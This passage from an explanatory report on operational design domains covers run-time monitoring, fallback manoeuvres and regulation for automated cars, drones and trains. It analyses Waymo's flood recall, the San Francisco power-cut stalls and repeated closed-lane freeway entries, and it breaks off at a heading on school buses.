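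An undetected exit may cause no obvious problem at first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer perform the manoeuvre that would bring it to a safe stop. If a fault occurs then, whether the vehicle stops safely could be a matter of luck.

### Limits on the map and limits on the street

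A car can tell whether it is breaking a freeway ban, a speed cap or a closing time using only its position, a speedometer and a clock. The NDS Association's standard format for navigation maps includes an attribute that records what automation may do on a given stretch of road, so a car can follow such a limit without interpreting the scene around it.

The system has to perceive flooding, traffic cones, glare and a police officer's signal. Glare is especially difficult because it can blind the camera needed to detect it.

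How fast a condition changes also matters, because a stored map can't show something that began a minute ago. CEDR (2022), the association of Europe's national road directors, sorts road information into five classes. The last column of the table below and the officer's signal are illustrations.

| How often it changes | Example | Where a monitor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| very seldom | road layout | stored map |
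| every few days | vegetation growth | map updates |
| every few hours | wet road surface | weather service or roadside station |
| every few minutes | variable message signs | live feed from a traffic centre |
| every few seconds | an officer's signal | the vehicle's own sensors |

A road that has been wet all morning can become impassable in 10 minutes. The list of road conditions in Kulmala (2023) separates puddles from heavy flooding that low vehicles may be unable to cross. The two differ mostly in depth, which a camera can't measure directly because it captures only the water's surface.

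### How run-time monitors work

The simplest monitor is the rule check described earlier, which compares sensor readings with the formal ODD specification. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, divides the safety argument into separate claims: the truck reads the conditions correctly, recognises that they put it outside the ODD, and starts the manoeuvre to a safe state. A truck can satisfy the first two claims but fail the third by continuing to drive.

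Rule checks can switch back and forth when a reading hovers near a threshold. If a car's limit is 4 mm of rain per hour and the reading wavers between 3.9 and 4.1, the car could leave and re-enter its ODD several times a minute. Engineers commonly prevent this by using two thresholds, so that the car responds at 4 mm but returns to normal only after the reading has stayed below 3 mm for some minutes.

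Data from outside the vehicle can fill gaps in what its sensors measure. A car may be unable to judge how thick a fog bank is until it enters, but a roadside weather station in the fog can send a warning ahead. TM4CAD's *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving*, from a CEDR research project, sets out what information traffic centres and automated vehicles would need to exchange about bad weather, roadworks and dissolving traffic jams. This information has to arrive in time, because if a weather feed updates every 10 minutes, a car at 40 mph can travel more than six miles before it receives news of a change. The car also needs a rule for when the feed sends nothing, which could mean good weather or a broken connection.

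An uncertainty estimate is meant to show whether a neural network has interpreted a camera image correctly, which the other two methods do not. A developer can run several separately trained networks on the same image. If they place the edge of a runway within a metre of one another, the aircraft can probably use the result, but it should not if they differ by 30 m. Networks trained on similar images may still agree on a wrong answer. Using a single network's confidence score takes less computation, but that score is often very high even when the network is wrong.

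Out-of-distribution detectors identify unfamiliar input by comparing incoming data with the training data. A basic version records the brightness, colour saturation, disorder and number of edges in each training image, and rejects any new image that is extreme in one of these respects. This causes some false alarms, because each check also rejects the most extreme familiar images. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of familiar images, together they reject up to 4%.

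Input can be unfamiliar to a system even well inside the ODD. As *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains, a trained model only approximates the ODD and leaves parts of it poorly covered. The shortage of pictures of wet runways at dusk, mentioned earlier, is one such gap, and an alarm triggered by such a runway would not mean that the aircraft had crossed its boundary.

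Vehicles can also compare sensors that tend to fail for different reasons. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar shows a large stationary object, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before it works out which. This doesn't help if one cause, such as mud across the front of the car, affects both sensors. In principle, a car could detect a flood by comparing its laser scan with a stored height map, since water half a metre deep makes the road appear half a metre higher than the map shows, provided that the scanner gets a usable reflection from the water.

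### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail to report that the system has left its boundary (a missed detection) or report an exit while the system is still inside (a false alarm). A more sensitive monitor usually misses fewer exits but raises more false alarms.

Because cars rarely leave their ODD, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips and a car leaves its ODD on 5 of them. If the monitor detects 90% of these exits and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips, it will produce an average of about 100 false alarms and 4.5 correct ones.

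| | Trips | Trips with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves its ODD | 5 | 4.5 |
| Car stays inside | 9,995 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 104 |

About 4% of the alarms are real. The other 100 or so lead to needless interventions, and on average the monitor still misses one exit in every 20,000 trips. If p is the share of trips with an exit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

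pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

For half of the alarms to be real, this monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one trip in 2,200.

The same monitor is much more useful in a storm. If 500 of 10,000 trips run into conditions outside the ODD, the monitor raises about 450 real alarms and 95 false ones, so 83% of its alarms are real. An operator could therefore use a weather feed to make the monitor more sensitive during heavy rain and less sensitive on dry days.

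Those rates are per trip, but a monitor checks many times during a trip. At 10 checks a second, a 20-minute trip involves 12,000 checks. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per trip would allow only one false alarm in about 1.2 million checks. Designers can have the monitor wait for several alarms in a row, which removes momentary errors but delays braking. Waiting does not remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a long stretch of shiny tarmac that resembles water.

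The usual performance measures can hide all this. In the fleet example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.95% of trips. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey of 68 studies, warns that standard metrics often misrepresent performance when faults are rare. It recommends putting the detection rate first for safety-critical equipment such as brakes, and watching false alarms where they would cause unnecessary maintenance stops.

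### Tests on runways, people and railway tracks

The aviation experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* used a small neural network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training images. It was wrong on about 20% of the test images, by a strict standard that counts a loosely placed box around the runway as an error.

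They then added monitors that could reject an image. The percentages below follow from the shares they published.

| What the monitor checked | Wrong results it rejected | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle, against the ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Image's appearance, against the training images | 20% | 19% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All of these together | 48% | 39% |

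A monitor that rejected images at random would score the same in both columns, and the first two monitors come close to that. The position check correctly identified when the aircraft was outside the approved approach path, because it had the recorded position and angle for every image. But the network often worked outside that path and often failed inside it, so even a perfect boundary monitor can be a poor predictor of mistakes.

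With all the monitors running, the network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% of all images when none were running. The researchers conclude that monitors like these reject too much good data to be used in safety-critical systems.

They also damaged the test images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In the thickest fog, the appearance check rejected 96% of the wrong results and 94% of the correct ones. It is therefore an excellent fog detector, which suits this ODD because the ODD excludes fog. An operator whose ODD included fog would lose many correct results. The check also missed some kinds of damage. A medium level of frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39%, yet the check accepted about 81% of those images.

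The position monitor could not have detected the fog. The ODD required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset contained no weather records, so the monitor checked only the approach path. The experiment also treated each image separately. A landing aircraft records a sequence of images, in which one bad frame may matter little, so the experiment cannot show how often a monitor would interrupt a real landing.

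A second experiment, by Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested a monitor meant to detect when an object detector misses people. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with a general-purpose vision model's representation of the same picture, and rejects the picture when the two diverge. They set it to a false-alarm rate of 5% and tested it on 2,693 ordinary photographs containing 10,777 people.

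Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted as safe, it found 84.5%, so it still missed roughly one person in six. With three established methods for detecting unfamiliar input in place of the monitor, the detector found only about 65%, so they hardly helped.

The figure for accepted pictures was 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, compared with 67% to 68% for the three older methods. It averaged 34.2% across six unfamiliar kinds of picture, though these included sketches, cartoons and tattoos, which have little bearing on driving. Zimmermann and colleagues set the alarm threshold on familiar photographs and left it unchanged for the others, so the 5% false-alarm rate may not hold in fog. Tests on ordinary photographs also don't show whether a moving car would get the warning early enough to brake.

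Distance is a harder problem for rail researchers. *SynRailObs* (2025) tested four object detectors, trained on synthetic railway scenes, on obstacles at different distances. It scored them from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Scores were 69 to 74 for obstacles within 15 m and 42 to 48 for those at 60 to 75 m. At 70 m, an obstacle was less than 20 pixels across.

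A train that slows at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 75 m only if it is travelling at about 37 km/h or less, even if it brakes the instant the obstacle comes into range. A detector of this kind might suit a depot or a slow tramway, but it could not replace the driver of a regional train. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) states that trains need far longer detection ranges than cars and that obstacle detection for rail is underdeveloped.

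The *SynRailObs* score also cannot be converted into false alarms per journey, which a railway would need to know before letting a detector apply the brakes. Early methods of detecting obstacles on the track often had high false-alarm rates in environmental noise, according to *RailVQA* (2026). Newer methods aim to lower these rates, but developers' claims have been difficult to compare without a shared test. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), which describes itself as the first set of benchmarks for railway perception, appeared only in April 2026.

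All three experiments used collections of images, so none measured how often vehicles in service leave their boundaries undetected. An operator could measure this for rain by comparing its cars' alarms with records from independent weather stations along their routes, which would include storms the cars had missed.

### Waymo's flood recall

In the best-documented case from actual service, the empty Waymo car described earlier detected floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, slowed down and still drove into it. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Heavy rain hit the city that month, and on 4 April somebody had to pull another empty Waymo car out of high water there, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

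According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a car on faster roads "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". Waymo estimated that all 3,791 of the recalled driving systems had this defect.

The software had detected the danger but did not make the car stop, so a better camera would not have fixed this. Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake in dry conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

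The word "potentially" matters, because a detector of this kind usually gives a probability. Designers have to choose how high it must be before the car stops. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm of driving into deep water and N the harm of stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)N, which means when

p > N / (N + H).

If driving into deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the car should stop once the probability of deep water exceeds about 2%. On a fast road, a following driver may hit a stationary car, so designers might judge deep water to be only 5 times as harmful as a needless stop. The car would then keep going until the probability reached 17%. The recall report does not explain why the software drove on, and these ratios are invented, but they show how two cars with identical detectors could behave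 differently at the same flood.

On the day of the second incident, Waymo narrowed its operating scope with the weather controls and map changes described earlier. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall. Because Waymo owned every affected car, it could apply the interim limits to the whole fleet on 20 April without relying on individual owners to bring cars to a garage.

These limits did not fix the defect in the driving software. NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to file an amended report describing a remedy. Waymo was still developing a permanent one.

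The interim limits replaced the car's judgment about water with a check of the map and the forecast. For example, the operator could mark a low-lying road as closed whenever heavy rain was likely, so the car would not have to decide whether to enter the water. This was a sensible response to a defect that Waymo could not fix immediately, but it closes some roads that stay dry and cannot protect a car from a flood that nobody predicted.

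### Floods that the forecast missed

Atlanta flooded later in May, after the interim limits had taken effect. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026) that the water had risen before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. One car needed recovery, and "a handful" of others were delayed.

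Rachael Knudsen, who works for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. If she is right about the speed, the software probably didn't detect the water at all, which is a different fault from the one in the recall report. Settling that would take more evidence than a passenger's account, such as the car's logs.

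The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from something like a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. No weather feed would warn of a burst main, so the car would have to rely on its own sensors and a sound rule for when to stop. By 25 May the company had suspended service in six American cities because of flooding, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

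Waymo had followed the San Francisco storm of 18 November for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still became stranded on flooded streets, the city's mayor said in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The company knew from the forecast that heavy rain was coming, but could not tell from it which junctions would flood or when.

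It is unclear whether those cars failed to detect the water or detected it but stopped too late. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes videos in which one car stood in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, and another idled in the road and instructed its passenger to stay inside.

When more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November and planned to bring it back gradually as the weather improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This limit worked without any car having to detect floodwater, but passengers also lost service on streets that never flooded.

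## Is stopping at the boundary safe?

Pausing a service before a storm works because the cars can still drive to a depot. A car that reaches its limit mid-trip has fewer choices, and designers usually have it stop. People who favour strict limits assume the vehicle can reach a safe state. Fire departments and some engineers dispute this, because a stopped vehicle can be a hazard.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the kind of transport. A train can usually stop safely because the signalling keeps other trains away from it. A car that stops in a live lane relies on the drivers behind it to notice. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

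A full fallback has five steps: a warning, a request for a person to take over, a manoeuvre, a stable state, and recovery, in which someone gets the vehicle moving again or removes it. Recovery is easy to neglect, and it went badly wrong in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads but need a driver ready to take over. When such a car reaches a limit, these steps follow.

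1. The system issues a transition demand, a visual signal with a sound or vibration. It also switches off any film or game on the car's own screens.
2. It keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down but should not normally stop.
3. After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more forceful.
4. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².
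5. It stops where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder. A car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane.
6. It switches itself off. The car stays put until a person moves it, and the automation becomes available again only after an engine restart.

The system may start the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe failure. A car that drives itself at more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, and should avoid making a driver approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s².

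If the limit is known to the system in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before the limit if the driver never responds. The figures in the table are based on the shortest permitted wait, no slowing during that wait, and braking at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Latest point for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
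| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m before the limit |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m before the limit |

When the system meets a limit it did not anticipate, it has to issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a fog bank 200 m ahead. If it does not slow down, it enters the fog after 5.5 seconds, when the driver still has at least 4.5 of the 10 seconds allowed to respond. The developer therefore has to design the car to drive safely for a short time outside its operational design domain (ODD). Ten seconds may also be too short, since some drivers in the takeover study described earlier needed more than 25.

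### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The UN rules of 2026 call the stable state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* records one of the late edits, which replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Minimal" suggests that no safer state was available, while "mitigated" means only that the risk has been reduced.

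Bryant Walker Smith regrets the new term in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith, a law professor who has worked on the SAE's levels of automation, has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He would not count pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver would not as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that does this arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4, because it relies on somebody else to complete the fallback.

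The definition affects what regulators learn. Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when needed. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out that the rules do not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, and that they do not define an unsafe stopping place. A robotaxi that made a controlled stop across a fire station's exit might therefore not trigger this report.

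Another clause, on unreasonable disruption of traffic, could cover such a stop, but the drafters were still revising their guidance on it in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026), they had also not fully explored how fallback should differ between systems with a user ready to take over and systems without one, and they recommended leaving out an explanation until the next phase of work.

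### When a drone loses its link

A drone that loses its radio link cannot hand over to its pilot, because the pilot's commands no longer reach it. The operator has to choose the fallback before take-off. A typical lost-link procedure works like this:

1. The drone stops receiving valid commands. It hovers or continues for a few seconds, since many interruptions are short.
2. The pilot's screen shows the loss. A larger drone with a transponder can switch to code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that nobody is in control of it.
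3. The drone climbs to a height that clears nearby obstacles and flies home, or to another landing site that the operator has chosen.
4. It lands and stops its motors. If it cannot reach a landing site, it may come down in an area where it is unlikely to hit anyone.
5. If the link returns on the way, the pilot can take control again. Otherwise somebody collects the drone and looks for the cause.

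Controllers need to know this plan in advance, because they cannot ask the pilot to change the drone's course. They can only move other aircraft out of its way.

Flying home is not always possible. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s through the air, with a 5 m/s wind behind it on the way out and enough charge for 14 minutes. It covers 6 km in 5 minutes, but the return trip against the wind takes 10, so it would come down about 600 m short. With airspeed v, wind speed w and flight time T, the farthest point from which it can return is

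x = T(v² − w²)/(2v),

which is 5.6 km here, before any reserve. Beyond that point, the drone needs a closer landing site.

Aircraft with people on board have a similar option. Garmin's Autoland system can choose a runway, announce the planned landing by radio, land the aircraft and stop the engines. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. Garmin described this as the system's first complete use in a real emergency. The airport could not use the runway until staff had moved the aircraft.

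### Trains stopped between stations

The signalling system gives a warning when a train nears the end of its movement authority, brakes the train if necessary, and then keeps other trains out of the section where it stands. To move again, the train needs a new movement authority. In Britain, an unattended train stopped by obstacle detection instead needs an authorised person to reactivate it.

Stopping a train can lead passengers to climb out and put themselves in danger. In March 2018, ice on the electric rail halted several trains near Lewisham in south-east London during the evening rush. After a long wait, people left one train, which was safe where it stood, and climbed down beside a live rail onto lines that were still open to traffic. Staff who find passengers on the track have to stop nearby trains and switch off the current, which can strand more people.

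Protective software can halt many trains at once. On 9 August 2019, two generators failed and the frequency of Britain's electricity supply briefly fell to 48.8 Hz. To protect equipment, the software on one family of Siemens trains shut down about 60 of them on lines through London, although the overhead wires still carried power. Drivers could restart some, but roughly half needed a technician with a laptop. Passengers would have avoided much of the delay if the software had been set to let drivers restart every train.

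Metro operators reduce the problem by choosing where trains stop. On many driverless lines, a train continues to the next platform if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations. Controllers can also hold a train at a platform until the next platform is free, so that a failure ahead does not strand it in a tunnel.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some stopped to wait for remote assistants to give the confirmation described earlier. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

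The times below come from filings by Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). The mayor's message appears in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark traffic signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
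| about 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo about a fire engine that cannot get past |
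| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but SFCTA counts at least 63 stops after which somebody had to retrieve the car. Its summary mistakenly gives the number of stops as the number of cars ("over 1500 Waymo robotaxis").

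Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, which is a fair reason not to count every stop as a failure. But working out how much the cars contributed to the gridlock would require the length and location of each stop, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, working in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a hearing in March 2026, a supervisor objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency. The number of assistants mattered more than their location, since an assistant in Arizona would have faced the same queue.

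Waymo told the hearing that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. One badly placed car at 2:20 pm was not enough evidence that hundreds would stall, but the surge at 5 pm was a clear signal, and Waymo took almost an hour to act on it.

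Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark a whole area as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in that area then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the cause of the queue, but also the remote assistant's check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often assistants used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo did not report in its filing.

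### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, holding up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

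These figures probably miss some incidents, since city staff had more urgent work than recording them. A comparison with one ordinary Saturday also cannot separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. The three cases in the fire department's dispatch records are stronger evidence, because each shows where and when a Waymo car obstructed a specific crew.

By the city's count, driverless cars had already interfered with San Francisco's first responders more than 50 times by 7 August 2023, in some cases by driving over fire hoses. In June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that in 2026 a bystander filmed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. Without the number of miles driven or emergencies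 attended, the city's count does not show whether driverless cars get in the way more often than human drivers do.

Moving a stopped robotaxi can take several attempts, whereas a human driver would usually respond to a shout. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals and then speak to the company through the car's external speaker or microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo and the city agreed at the March hearing that the city relies too much on first responders for this work.

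### Stop, leave, continue or hand over

Which response is safest depends partly on how soon help will arrive. Suppose a car with a damaged sensor is in a freeway lane. Let h be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits it while it stands there, T the number of minutes until somebody removes it, and r the chance of a crash if it drives on slowly to the next exit. If both kinds of crash are equally harmful and the chances are small, stopping is better when

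hT < r.

If h is 1 in 10,000 and r is 1 in 2,000 (both invented values), the car should stop when help will come within five minutes and otherwise drive on. If the damage raises r to 1 in 50, the car should stop even when help is three hours away. An operator with faster recovery crews can therefore set a stricter rule for stopping. The calculation should also include harm to people the stopped car blocks, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

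| Response | When it is better | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | the vehicle can no longer sense or steer reliably, or any movement might hurt someone | other vehicles hit it, or it blocks them |
| Leave by a safe route | a known stopping place is near and the vehicle can still reach it | it travels outside its limits on the way |
| Continue with reduced function | slowing down or keeping a larger distance restores the safety margin | conditions worsen before the margin returns |
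| Hand over | a person is ready and has enough time | the person is slow, distracted or dealing with another vehicle |

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over in October 2023 should have stayed where it was. But a drone at the edge of its permitted area should usually turn back, because landing immediately could endanger people below.

Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* proposes a test of whether a car can continue. When rain begins, a following distance that was safe on a dry road may be too short. The car checks whether it could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and how long it would need to restore a safe distance. If either result is unacceptable, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre.

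For example, a car might be 40 m behind a lorry and need a 60 m gap in the rain. It can open the gap to 60 m in 10 seconds by travelling 2 m/s slower than the lorry. Stopping in the lane would expose it to traffic from behind for much longer, so continuing is the better choice if the car's brakes could cope with an emergency during those 10 seconds.

### When the whole fleet reaches a limit

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when hundreds use it at once. An operator can estimate the wait beforehand. If N cars request help at once, each answer takes s minutes and c assistants are available, the last car waits about Ns/c minutes. With 800 cars, 30 seconds per answer and 70 assistants, the last car waits almost six minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction where the traffic lights are out.

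The operator would need 400 assistants to reduce the longest wait to one minute. If a message about the power cut made 90% of the requests unnecessary, the existing 70 assistants could answer the rest in about 35 seconds. When requests share a cause like this, sending every car the same information is far more effective than hiring staff.

However, the message has to reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Each car therefore needs a stored plan for losing contact, such as finishing its trip if the route is clear and otherwise parking at the next suitable kerb. Kerb space is limited, and 800 parked cars at 6 m each would fill 4.8 km of it. The operator should choose parking places in advance and exclude fire station exits, hospital approaches and evacuation routes.

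The city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended rides, which also shows that a suspension does not clear the streets. An operator could make recovery capacity part of its operating scope, for example by refusing new trips once the average wait for an assistant exceeds 30 seconds and starting to bring cars in if the wait keeps rising. It could also keep a separate line for emergency dispatchers, so that an ambulance crew never waits behind routine calls.

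Drone operators face the same problem. If 40 drones lose their link at the same time and return to one landing pad that can take one drone a minute, the last must stay in the air for 40 minutes, which is longer than many drone batteries last. The operator can assign the drones different return heights and spread them over several landing sites.

SFMTA wants the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the power cut raised no safety issue that the commission's current rulemaking should address, because the company had already identified improvements. Those improvements deal mainly with dark traffic lights. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators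 should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, which could block roads and cut communications at the same time. SFMTA has the better case, because a company cannot test alone whether its cars will keep clear of the routes that fire crews choose during an emergency.

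## Are violations found and corrected?

How much to trust an assurance like Waymo's after the San Francisco power cut depends on what usually happens once a company finds a fault. An ODD or a permit protects people only if somebody notices when a car breaks the limit, reports it and fixes the cause. People who trust developers or permits think this mostly works, since companies record every trip and regulators can demand the records. Critics reply that outsiders are often the first to report violations, and that the same violation comes back after the repair.

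### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes are the best-documented test of the two positions. The events up to June in the table come from the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA and amended on 2 July 2026. The later events come from two summaries of the company's November filing, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

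| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has changed how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
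| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and cars begin returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | The California DMV bans driverless Waymo cars from freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in every market |
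| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo made three corrections between April and early November, and cars entered closed lanes again after each one. The first dealt with planned closures. The second was the June software, which was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone.

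The third correction, on 6 November, only reduced the cars' exposure, so they could still encounter a closure that Waymo did not know about. Over the previous 37 days, there had been an incident every four or five days on average. Three more then occurred within three days, which does not suggest that the narrower scope worked, although the three entries may amount to a single failure if several cars followed one another into the same badly marked closure.

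Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November and had applied an interim remedy to all 4,488 vehicles by the 11th, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The DMV's ban took effect the same day. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but to end the ban Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. On 30 November Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

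### Which dates and counts agree

Waymo's filing dates the cars' return to freeways to 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates it to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Both could be right if the June trips carried no paying passengers, but the filing does not specify whether they did.

The two recalls also covered different groups of vehicles. The June recall was limited to fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver, while the November recall also included the sixth generation. The rise from 3,871 to 4,488 therefore does not measure how much the fleet grew.

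The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame belong among the first eight, not the last group of three, because the DMV dated that incident to 5 November, according to Kelety. The DMV also described a single incident, whereas Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the last three cars entered on separate occasions. The car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 on 6 November may also be among the eight, since Tiền Phong reports that some of those entries were into lanes closed by patrol vehicles.

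Press reports from before the filing therefore describe at most four of the 11 incidents. A video had made the Interstate 280 incident famous, and the DMV disclosed the three Burlingame cars in its statement of 17 November. At least seven incidents, including all three on 9 November, seem to have become public only through the recall. Regulators may have known sooner, since Waymo told Quartz (2026) in June that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" about the earlier entries.

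### How long a clean record has to last

About two months passed between the reported return on 29 July and the first entry in the November filing. During that time, the repair could easily have looked successful.

The filing dates the pre-recall entries to three days in roughly six months of freeway service, or one day with entries every two months. If the new software had changed nothing and such days came at random, the chance of two months without one would still have been e⁻¹, or 37%. For 95% confidence that they had become rarer, Waymo would have needed about six months without one, with the same amount of freeway driving. The filing also mentions undated "other events". If those were further entries, the old rate was higher and a shorter period without entries would have been enough.

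### School buses

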